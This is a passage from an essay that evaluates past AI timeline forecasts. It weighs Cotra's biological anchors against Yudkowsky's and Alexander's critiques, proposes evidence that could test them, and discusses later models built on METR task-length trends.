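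The horizons have not had a clear test either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people. Alexander argues that the seconds-long horizon is ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks of that length and are not yet transformative. But Cotra's horizon is the time a model needs for feedback in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Models that learn mainly by predicting the next word can now finish tasks that take a person hours or longer, which seems to favour her short-horizon anchor.

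Several kinds of evidence could separate the two readings:

- **Old methods on new hardware.** Researchers could train the network designs of 2015 or 2020 with far more compute. If these catch up with newer designs at roughly the predicted cost, treating better algorithms as a multiplier on compute is reasonable. If they stop improving, Yudkowsky's complaint about Go was correct and the multiplier hides changes of method that no trend could have predicted.
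- **Comparisons with nature.** The commenter who defended the method suggested comparing many more inventions with their natural counterparts, fixing the measures in advance, and repeating the exercise for 1950 and 2000. A stable gap would justify using the brain as a guide, and an erratic one would not.
- **The level at which transformative AI arrives.** At 10.7-fold growth, the largest training runs of late 2026 are worth about 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. Arrival between 10^31 and 10^35 would fit Cotra's most heavily weighted anchors. That range is so wide that a hit would prove little, but an arrival far outside it would count strongly against them.

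On present evidence, Cotra's trend model was sound except for its treatment of algorithms, and Yudkowsky was right to doubt that the biological numbers added much. He also seems to have been right that her dates would prove too late, although he thought this would probably be because of a new kind of AI. Instead, the existing kind improved faster than she forecast.

### What later models kept

Crox graded Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which kept Cotra's framework and added a feedback effect, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* thinks the original dates were too late mainly because they left out this feedback. Alexander disagrees, because in February 2026 the effect had barely begun, while algorithms had been improving faster than forecast for years.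 His explanation fits the data up to that point better.

Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project still count effective compute, but they estimate how much is needed from METR's measurements of task length instead of from the brain. Their first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they report slightly earlier dates than before and somewhat more confidence in them.

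Forecasters using this approach can check the trend in task length every few months, whereas nobody could check estimates of the computation done by ancestral nematodes. They still have to judge how long the tasks need to be. The team guessed that AI would seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months, but those lengths may not closely match the ones METR measures.
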